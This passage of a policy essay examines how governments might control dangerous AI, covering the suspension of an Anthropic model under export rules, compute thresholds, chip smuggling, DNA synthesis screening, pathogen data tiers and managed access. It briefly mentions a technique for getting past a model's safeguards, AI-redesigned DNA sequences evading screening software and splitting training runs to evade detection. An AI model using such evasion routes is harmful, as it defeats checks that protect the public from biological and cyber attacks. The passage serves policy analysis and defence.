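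The department could have argued that access can leak some of what a model can do, because a rival can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Rozenshtein also thought that particular answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled "technology". He called the legal framework plausible on its face, but no court ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

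The suspension ended through negotiation. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and promised the government early access to future models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security.

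A single government letter took a leading model offline worldwide within hours, which no American law on frontier AI had come close to doing. But the government had published no standard that Anthropic could have met beforehand, and it gave the company no hearing before the order took effect. Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should specify in law when and how. The same month as the letter, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

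The order worked because Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled. If Anthropic had published them on 9 June, the letter could not have disabled copies people had already downloaded. Software widely available to the public is also generally exempt from the export rules, so the legal case would have been harder to make.

### Finding developers who never apply

The Commerce Department knew where to send its letter because Anthropic had announced the model. A developer who skips the license application will probably not announce its model, so supporters of licensing would find such developers through the computing power they use.

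Cloud companies that rent out chips could check their customers much as banks do. They would verify who the customer is, who ultimately owns the business and what it plans to do. They would then watch for usage that looks like a large training run, report it and refuse to continue unless the customer had a licence. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule covering part of this system. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without making the rule final.

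A provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, even if it can't see the data. But a developer could split a run among several providers so that each saw only a part below the threshold. Splitting a run makes training slower and more awkward, since the chips have to exchange results constantly, and a central register of large customers would make splitting riskier. Customer checks also miss companies that own their chips. Biden's 2023 executive order covered those companies by requiring anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and size. By the earlier estimate, such a cluster could complete a 10²⁶ run in about a month. Trump revoked the order before it produced a lasting system.

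Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. These export controls serve a different purpose from licensing domestic developers, but they are the best available test of whether a government can decide who gets computing power.

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling is hard to detect. If even a quarter of the median number were as powerful as an H100 and ended up in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 90 days.

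Prosecutors have caught some smugglers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million in Nvidia chips. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, has moved more slowly. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling to China before the Justice Department took over in late 2025. In November 2026, after Megaspeed had already been a major Nvidia customer, the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which restricts what exporters may send to listed companies.

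A Chinese developer may be able to use restricted chips without smuggling them. Until recently it could rent them in data centres outside China, and the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this only on 16 November 2026. The US government has also relaxed its controls. By May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. Controls on supply depend on the government's willingness to refuse sales, which a single trade negotiation can change.

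Location checks might make smuggling harder. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act would require such checks on advanced chips sold abroad, and it is one of several bills whose provisions lawmakers are trying to attach to the annual defence bill. Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The method can show that a chip has not left Malaysia, for example, but not who is using it over the internet. A chip that stops replying may be in China or just unplugged.

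### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

All of this assumes that a dangerous model takes a lot of computation, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less. *Certified Safe* notes that the best model of 2021, with 280 billion parameters, scored lower on a standard test than a model from late 2023 with only 7 billion.

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, then after three years a developer can do with 10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations what once took 10²⁶. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the developer needs only 10²⁶ ÷ 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²³. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss a model trained with either amount. The table also shows how many H100 chips a 90-day run would need, using the earlier estimate.

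| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations needed after three years | H100 chips for a 90-day run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10²⁶ | About 32,000 |
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | About 5,500 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 1,200 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 150 |

The falling number of chips in the last column is a problem even for a regulator who lowers the threshold in time, because 32,000 chips fill a large data centre while 150 fit in a modest server room.

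The true rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or roughly 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, so sixfold is slightly above that range. The paper measured performance by how well models predict text. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the ability to help with a biological weapon, which may depend more on specialised data than on general efficiency.

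Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing, so a threshold fixed in law is likely to miss dangerous models. Smaller models often outperform larger ones. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools, better data or more time to work on each answer, and little of that counts as training computation.

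DeepSeek-V3, for example, which a Chinese company published in December 2024, rivalled leading closed models on many tests, according to its developers. It uses 37 billion parameters for each fragment of text and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Evo 2, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-thirtieth of the American threshold.

Regulators could lower the threshold every year to match the gains in efficiency. This would keep the same capabilities under the rule but bring in more and more developers, including many with harmless models. Meanwhile, the largest training runs are using more computation. According to *Certified Safe*, the computation used in training has grown more than fourfold per year since 2017. A single threshold can't serve every regulatory aim, because a regulator who wants to supervise only the leading companies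 should raise it, while one who worries about a fixed danger, such as the ability to design a pandemic virus, should lower it.

Capability triggers avoid the problem by requiring a licence for any model that can do certain dangerous things, however little computation went into it. But nobody knows for certain what a model can do before training it. Tests at checkpoints during training help, but only if the developer runs them and reports the results honestly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends combining capability triggers with computation thresholds. The threshold would only determine which models are examined more closely, and the results of that examination would determine what the developer has to do. This is sensible for general-purpose models, but a model trained with too little computation to reach the threshold would not be examined.

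Whoever sets the threshold also has to be able to change it quickly. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a two-year delay would let through models one-ninth the size of those Congress meant to cover.

### What licensing would mean for the five developers

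A licence requirement at 10²⁶ operations would not affect the university group, because its genome model was trained with far fewer. A much lower threshold for biological models might cover the group if the law counted the original training as well as the fine-tuning. A few researchers would then need government approval for perhaps a week's work. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations, but these would not shorten the wait for approval.

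Licensing works best on frontier companies, because their data centres are easy to find and being refused a licence would cost them a product worth billions. If only deployment required a licence, a company could still train a dangerous model and use it in its own laboratories, so the regulator would also need authority over training.

The design would not cover the small biology company. Training a model as large as Evo 2 in 90 days would take about 700 H100 chips, and many biological models need far fewer. If legislators added a lower trigger for models trained on biological sequences, the company's cloud provider would be the most likely to notice an unlicensed run. But the provider would need to know what kind of data its customer was using, and it could not tell that from the number of chips rented.

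A foreign company doesn't need an American licence to train a model at home. The United States can only make it harder for the company to get chips and cloud services, and this works better against a firm that needs 32,000 chips than one that needs 1,200. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill might treat publishing the model's weights to American users as deployment, but its daily fine would be as hard to collect as a state fine.

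An individual at home might legally have to comply too. The bill covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce, which could include someone who fine-tunes a large enough downloaded model and sells the result, but not someone who fine-tunes it for private use. Fine-tuning on a personal computer involves no cloud provider or unusual purchase of chips. Like dual-use review, licensing could stop an individual at home only by preventing the original developer from publishing the weights.

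## The case for controlling materials, data and access instead of models

Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded open-weight model can't hurt anybody with a biological design until they turn it into DNA and then into something that infects people. That takes materials that somebody else usually sells. Some biosecurity specialists would therefore put the binding rules on those materials and on the laboratory data used to train models on dangerous viruses, and leave the models themselves mostly unregulated.

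Supporters of this approach have little faith in safeguards built into biological AI models. A chatbot can refuse a request that sounds malicious, but a genome model takes in one DNA sequence and returns another, and neither sequence reveals what the user wants it for. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, observes that such models cannot recognize intent or refuse a request, so safety has to depend mostly on controls outside the model.

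Controlling materials also avoids the problem with compute thresholds, because a DNA supplier can check an order the same way whether the design came from a frontier model, a small model or a textbook.

### How synthesis screening works

Biologists can order a gene by typing its sequence into a supplier's website, and the DNA arrives by post. In 2002 scientists synthesised poliovirus chemically, which showed that this technology could also produce a pathogen. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private firms responded first, with screening software in the mid-2000s. The US government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010.

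Synthesis screening examines both the order and the customer. Software first compares the order with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A specialist may need to review a close match, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones. The supplier then has to establish who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the sequence. Suppliers should readily approve a virology laboratory with a biosafety committee and turn away a stranger who won't explain the order. Federal guidance described in *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, from the health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, extends the customer check to everyone who will receive the material.

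Finally, the supplier ships or refuses the order, reports anything suspicious and keeps a record. Even if the software misses something, investigators may later be able to use the record to trace a dangerous organism back to whoever ordered the DNA.

The screening software also needs constant maintenance, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The article reports that in 2025 researchers found some AI-redesigned sequences could get past the software, and that screening companies had to issue fixes.

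### The DNA screening policy

President Biden's 2023 executive order made screening a condition of federal funding. President Trump's Executive Order 14292 withdrew that requirement in May 2025 and called for a replacement. The White House released one on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, as the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains its main provisions in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

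Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must run every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

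The minimum length matters because a supplier can recognise a whole viral gene much more easily than a small piece of one. The framework that the policy replaced initially had suppliers screen stretches of 200 nucleotides, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). A minimum of 50 catches smaller pieces but probably also produces more false alarms, since unrelated organisms are more likely to share a short stretch than a long one.

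NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous sequences past them. This should make breaches easier to detect than under the High-Risk Life Sciences Policy, because an auditor can place a suspicious order with a DNA supplier and see whether it arrives, rather than having to argue about what a virologist could have predicted when signing an attestation. Screeners will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which would make it harder for a supplier to ignore a warning about a valuable customer.

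The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Federally funded researchers must buy these from certified suppliers too, and each machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

The penalties match those of the High-Risk Life Sciences Policy, including liability under the False Claims Act. The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, and they will take full effect in October 2027.

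### Who and what the policy misses

Like the High-Risk Life Sciences Policy, the DNA screening policy binds only those who receive federal life sciences funding, and a person planning a biological attack is unlikely to have such funding. Agencies are supposed to implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI notes that nothing enforces this. A supplier with many university customers may decide to screen everyone because that is easier than running two systems. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

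*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a news report in *Science*, describes how American biosecurity experts received the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy, but objected that it does not cover orders shorter than 50 nucleotides. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules on benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use. She added that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

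Supporters of screening accept some of this. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has made DNA security one of its main programmes, but Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, concede that new laboratory techniques have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own. They are working on screening for shorter sequences and securing benchtop machines, although as far as they can tell nobody works full-time on securing them. They say they would give screening a lower priority if technical progress made it less reliable.

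Funding is another weakness. NIST has to write standards, verify screeners and test suppliers within a year, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubted that the money would arrive. A future president could also withdraw the policy as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's.

### A law for every supplier

A statute could close the funding gap by placing the duty on DNA sellers. On 3 June 2026, a group of scientists, AI developers and former White House officials published an open letter asking Congress to require screening and recordkeeping for all synthetic DNA and RNA orders and for synthesis equipment. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which reprints the text, reports that supporters ranged from the chief executives of major AI laboratories to AI sceptics.

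The signatories could support screening without agreeing about AI. The letter calls the evidence on present-day danger "genuinely mixed", which fairly describes the uplift trials, and argues that screening made sense long before chatbots. The coalition is unusual, but its AI companies were endorsing a duty that would fall mostly on others. The support of the big American synthesis companies is more telling because they would have to comply. According to NTI, they have endorsed legislation for the whole US market. Many already screen voluntarily and have to compete with firms that avoid the expense.

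Republican Senator Tom Cotton, joined by Democrat Amy Klobuchar, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* says the bill would also set up a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and order a review of federal biosecurity powers. Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion piece supporting the bill, says the rules would cover every provider that sells to American customers and include audits and adversarial tests.

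The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI sees strengths in both and wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers resellers and makers of benchtop machines as well as DNA suppliers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. The open letter had urged Congress to act before its current session ends, but NTI now aims for early in the next one, when both bills will need to be reintroduced.

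In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests also using federal purchasing requirements, which could extend screening to companies that sell to the government but take no research grants. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. Large suppliers that helped write the rules might favour requirements that smaller competitors couldn't afford.

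No law would catch every order. Monrad and colleagues hope that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen orders and 90% will recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) would stop a dangerous order. A buyer who picked a supplier at random would probably fail, but an attacker could seek out a lax one. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want public policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers are lax.

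### Restricting a narrow band of new data

Synthesis screening takes place once a design exists. A proposal led by the lawyer Doni Bloomfield, published in *Science* in February 2026, would intervene earlier by restricting the data from which models learn. It would limit public access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data" (quoted in Newsmax). The idea came out of the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, according to Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) in *Scaling Laws*. Scientists at the original 1975 conference agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA.

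Data may be easier to control than models because the most useful kind is expensive to produce. Anyone can download a viral genome, but measuring how mutations affect a virus takes a laboratory, skilled staff and often live pathogens. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect AI tools for biology to keep depending on large biological datasets. If so, lack of access to the data would limit what someone with a powerful computer could do.

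*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels in detail. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed conditions of access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biology | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
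| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals | Accredited identity and a hardware key |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for the specific use, inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | Changes that strengthen such traits in viruses that could cause human pandemics | Advance screening of the user, inside a secure research environment |

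A scientist planning to produce such data would classify it before starting, ideally with a simple official tool. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new national body, the Pathogen Data Board, would review the most worrying projects itself. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body.

Anyone who wanted to use restricted data would have to prove their identity and sign an agreement about its purpose. At the upper levels of restriction, they would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data instead of receiving a copy, and a reviewer would check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY already gives researchers access to health records this way in England. For AI, the system would also have to stop users from removing the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Training a large model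 there would need much more computing power than most health research, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared facility.

Bloomfield and colleagues designed the scheme partly in reaction to the faults of dual-use review. They want objective rules to replace the "reasonably anticipated" standard, and an enforcer that is not also the main funder of the research. Unlike a grant condition, the rules would bind all scientists, including those in private companies. That would meet the tests of legal force and an identifiable duty-holder, at least if Congress acted. If Congress was slow, they would accept an early version from NIH, which would leave the usual gap for private research. They say much less about penalties.

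### What data controls cannot undo

The proposal covers only new data. Scientists have published viral genomes for decades, and as Axios put it, high-risk data cannot be recalled once it reaches the open web. So the proposal could slow the growth of dangerous capabilities, but it would not remove those that developers can already build from public files.

Nobody knows how much difference new data will make. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what viruses do are particularly useful for training dangerous models. They acknowledge that several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models could learn enough from sequences. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt that excluding pathogen data would do much to limit dangerous capabilities, because design methods often rely on unrelated or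 widely available data.

Restrictions also hinder public health work, because sharing pathogen genomes helps scientists detect outbreaks and design vaccines. The World Health Organization considers this sharing crucial. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that was causing a significant outbreak. This exception is sensible, but it would have to take effect within days. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, describes a tension between tiered access and the pressure to share data quickly in an emergency.

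Some developers, including the makers of Evo 2, have already excluded sensitive data voluntarily. The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and the model did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. Such exclusions are not reliable once others have the weights, because they can retrain the model on the missing data.

Pannu told Axios that these developers were making their "best guess" because they have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a meaningful risk. An official classification would give that guidance to developers who want to be careful, but it would do less about private datasets. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that proprietary or state-controlled datasets may give a model abilities that outsiders can't easily evaluate.

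### Managed access to biological models

A developer that has already trained a capable model can still choose who gets to use it. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by NTI, propose matching the checks on users to the danger of the tool. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes their four risk levels. A program that predicts how proteins interact would be in the lowest level, and its users might face no checks. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and on laboratory measurements of their behaviour would be in the highest. Its users might have to document their project and show that their institution oversees it.

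The form of access matters as much as the identity check. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still supervise users, so it can reasonably admit more people than if it handed out the weights. Managed access can be the less restrictive choice, since the alternative for a very dangerous model may be to release nothing.

General-purpose chatbots could use a similar system. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions that measures when models refuse biological requests, recommends that chatbots refuse the most dangerous requests from almost everyone, answer some sensitive ones for verified scientists, and answer harmless ones freely. Other fields already verify researchers through their institutions, but AI companies have not systematically done this for biosecurity.

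None of this is compulsory, and academic developers have reasons to avoid it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* reports, from its author's experience on academic promotion committees, that they reward open code and open weights, and that most would not count a managed release as a comparable achievement. Somebody also has to maintain the servers long after the grant ends. National laboratories and small organisations that tried managed access struggled to find guidance. A funder could change some of these incentives by paying for hosting and counting a managed release as a research output.

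### RAND's nine-part strategy

A person might ask a chatbot about a virus, order some DNA and hire a laboratory for some of the work, and each company would see only its own part. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026) argues that present safeguards are too fragmented to detect such a pattern and proposes nine measures that would work together.

Three of the measures restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, through safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive ones. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that these would protect some of the tools and datasets that are producing medical advances. A fourth measure expands the screening of products and customers for biological materials. Three more aim to deter attackers through early warning, better tracing of attacks to their source, and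 a fast response to outbreaks. An attack that doctors could contain within weeks is less attractive to someone planning it. The last two are monitoring the use of AI models in real time and sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

RAND does not expect every measure to work on every attacker. Losing access to materials and information may stop a lone individual with little money or training. A state programme or a well-funded group can find another way, so the better hope there is to make an attack harder or the attackers more likely to be caught.

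One reason to pool warnings from AI companies and DNA suppliers is that it would reduce false alarms. Suppose that 10 of an AI company's 10 million users are planning an attack. A monitor that flags nine in ten of them and one in 1,000 other users would produce 9 real warnings and about 10,000 false ones, more than any police force could investigate. Suppose also that every user orders DNA and that the suppliers' checks have the same error rates. If the two systems made unrelated mistakes, both would flag only about 18 people, 8 of whom would be planning an attack. In practice, the mistakes would overlap a good deal, because an honest virologist is likely to be flagged by both.

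Such a system needs a body that can receive the warnings, legal permission to share them, and limits on what the police may do with a scientist's search history. Monrad and colleagues want to develop channels for passing signs of misuse to law enforcement, and to extend safeguards to contract and automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. RAND concedes that some of its measures will take years to build. Monitoring AI use would also miss open-weight models run on private computers.

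### Harms that need no DNA

Controls on biological materials do not stop purely digital attacks. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers or write thousands of false news stories does not need to order anything from a DNA supplier. The government restricted Claude Fable 5 over software vulnerabilities, which synthesis screening would not have addressed. Most of the harms that Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe, such as machine-made text that overwhelms fact-checkers, also fall outside these controls. Monitoring and managed access could help with some of these harms, but only while the developer keeps control of the weights.

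Even some weapons fall outside these controls. The nerve agents in Urbina's exercise contain no DNA, so controlling them depends on separate rules for chemical suppliers. The proposed data levels cover only viruses and would leave data on dangerous bacteria open. Anyone worried mainly about these dangers, or about a model that escapes its developer's control, would still need rules for the models themselves.

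### What these controls would mean for the five developers

The university group has to buy any DNA from certified suppliers, but it does not need to buy DNA to fine-tune a genome model. The data rules would affect the group more, because to train on new measurements at the upper levels, it would have to work inside the secure environment and leave the weights there. It could still fine-tune on viral genomes that are already public and, unless its funder objected, publish the result.

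A frontier AI company has no duties under the DNA screening policy unless it takes federal life sciences funding. RAND's strategy would give it a larger role, because it can see what its users do and could share warning signs. Synthesis screening also gives the company some protection if a user gets past its chatbot's safeguards, because a DNA supplier may still refuse the order.

The small biology company can currently buy from any supplier willing to sell. Under S. 3741, its suppliers would have to screen its orders, but the company could still publish its model. If Congress created the Pathogen Data Board, the company would have to follow the same data rules as a university. Managed access might suit its investors, since it could charge for a model it keeps on its own servers.

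None of these controls would stop the foreign company from publishing a model trained on public data. But an American who used the model to design a virus would still have to obtain the DNA, and a supplier can check the order without knowing which model produced the design. If that person ordered from abroad, whether the order was checked would depend largely on the other country's screening rules.

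The individual at home is the strongest argument for a universal screening law. Research review and licensing could stop this person only by keeping the model's weights from being published, whereas a DNA supplier could refuse an order years after the model became public. Under current policy, however, the supplier might not screen the order. The individual has no federal grant, and a supplier with only private customers may fill the order without screening it unless the DNA itself counts as a select agent.

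## The case against binding controls on AI research

Opponents of binding controls on AI have different objections. Civil libertarians object to censorship, open-source developers to the loss of useful tools, some scientists to vague rules and extra paperwork, and the Trump administration to anything that might slow American companies. Someone can support mandatory screening by every DNA supplier and still think the government should not decide who may train or publish a model. Some of the opponents' arguments are much stronger against one kind of rule than another.

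### Research and code as free speech

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research from "constraint". The US Constitution has no such clause, so the American argument relies on the First Amendment's protection of speech. A scientific paper is speech, and programmers argue that source code is too, because they use it to explain methods to one another. If code is speech, a rule that requires official permission before publishing it is a prior restraint. American courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other limit on speech, because they let officials block speech before the public sees it.

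Opponents' best precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a munition and told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish a program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeals judges held that this licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. But the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

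Other appeals courts have accepted that code is speech but let the government regulate what the code does. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) took this approach to encryption software, and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. Under the test in these cases, a rule aimed at a program's function can stand if it serves a substantial interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. Preventing a pandemic is plainly a substantial interest, so the parties would argue about whether the rule was narrow enough.

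The free-speech argument is harder to make for model weights than for source code, because programmers can read code but nobody can learn an idea by looking through a hundred billion numbers. Rozenshtein, who found the legal theory behind the Fable 5 order plausible, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. No American appeals court appears to have decided the question. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

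Courts have occasionally blocked the publication of even ordinary prose. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. The Dutch government required Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two H5N1 experiments, to get an export licence before publishing his results. He applied under protest and sued. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the requirement was lawful.

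The free-speech argument is strongest against a rule that would make scientists clear their papers with an official, and fairly strong against a licence to publish source code. It is much weaker against limits on computing power or a duty to admit an auditor. Its strength against disclosure laws is less certain. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define terms such as hate speech. A frontier developer could try the same argument against SB 53, though a court would probably be more tolerant of a product-safety rule. Funding conditions are safer from challenge because the government does not have to fund anyone's research, but the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government cannot use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme.

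### What a model adds to existing tools

Defenders of open-weight models complain that critics ignore what a criminal could already do with a search engine and a library. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, turned this complaint into a method for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. An analyst first states who would do what with the model, then estimates how serious that threat is without open models and how well present defences deal with it. The analyst then asks what the model adds, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

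A language model can write a convincing phishing email, but email filters and browser warnings stop many attacks however well the emails are written. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed published studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. They were more worried about fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce.

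This result means only that nobody had measured the risk properly, though people sometimes read it as reassurance. Researchers have since begun to measure the risk with uplift trials, and the results so far are mixed.

Risk assessments can easily overlook the benefits of openness. Outside researchers can test an open-weight model for flaws without the developer's permission, and a hospital can run it on records that it isn't allowed to send to another company. In 2025, researchers used freely available protein-design tools to expose gaps in DNA screening software. But they put their most sensitive data under managed access, so they evidently thought openness had limits.

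The marginal-risk argument has influenced policy. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised President Biden on such matters, used it to recommend against restricting open weights for the time being, while urging the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from other public sources. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it defended Fable 5 by saying that other models could do the same.

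The method is flawed because its baseline moves with each release. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% over the previous model, no single release looks alarming, but after 20 releases the chance is about 2.65 times what it was (1.05²⁰). Companies can loosen their standards in the same way. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only if OpenAI first judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A regulator could avoid the problem by fixing the baseline, for example at what a person could do with the tools of 2023. It would still have to allow for later improvements in fine-tuning, because a model that adds little risk when it is released may add more two years later.

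### What virologists think of the categories

The complaint about paperwork comes from people who have worked under dual-use rules. Walsh and Gronvall (2025) report in *Virologist Opinions* that when NSABB proposed a wider policy in 2023, many virologists objected that it would cover too much research whose benefits far outweighed its risks, and feared that it would overburden reviewers.

Walsh and Gronvall wanted to know what virologists thought about AI. Between May and July 2024 they approached 84 people, most of them found through publications on virology policy, and interviewed 21 for about 45 minutes each. They left out an interview with an epidemiologist who had little hands-on virology experience and sorted the answers from the other 20 by theme. Nineteen of those 20 interviews were with academic virologists.

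Hardly any interviewees wanted a list of experiments that scientists should never run on a computer. Some thought the real danger arose only in the laboratory, where biosafety rules already apply. When Walsh and Gronvall asked what evidence would show that a model could design a "novel pathogen", many first objected to the term, which could mean a slightly altered coronavirus or a virus that does something no virus has done before. Definition aside, everyone who answered wanted laboratory data. But interviewees also saw serious danger, and little if any benefit, in making a possible new pathogen merely to test a model.

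The 2024 US policy illustrates a difficulty with rules based on capabilities. It encouraged institutions to oversee models that might help design a "novel biological agent". A committee that can't define that phrase, or safely test whether a model can help design such an agent, will produce documents without learning much about the model.

However, the interviews do not support abandoning oversight. Walsh and Gronvall did not measure how much paperwork the virologists had, and the virologists mostly asked to be involved while officials were drafting the rules. A few thought researchers who work on certain pathogens should have no expectation of privacy, which is stricter than current policy. The sample was also small and almost entirely academic, and three-quarters of the people approached did not take part. Very few of the interviewees knew the policy debate well, and most did not yet use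 AI routinely. Some doubted that AI could improve on nature in making pathogens dangerous, but they said so before the Evo models had produced working bacterial viruses.

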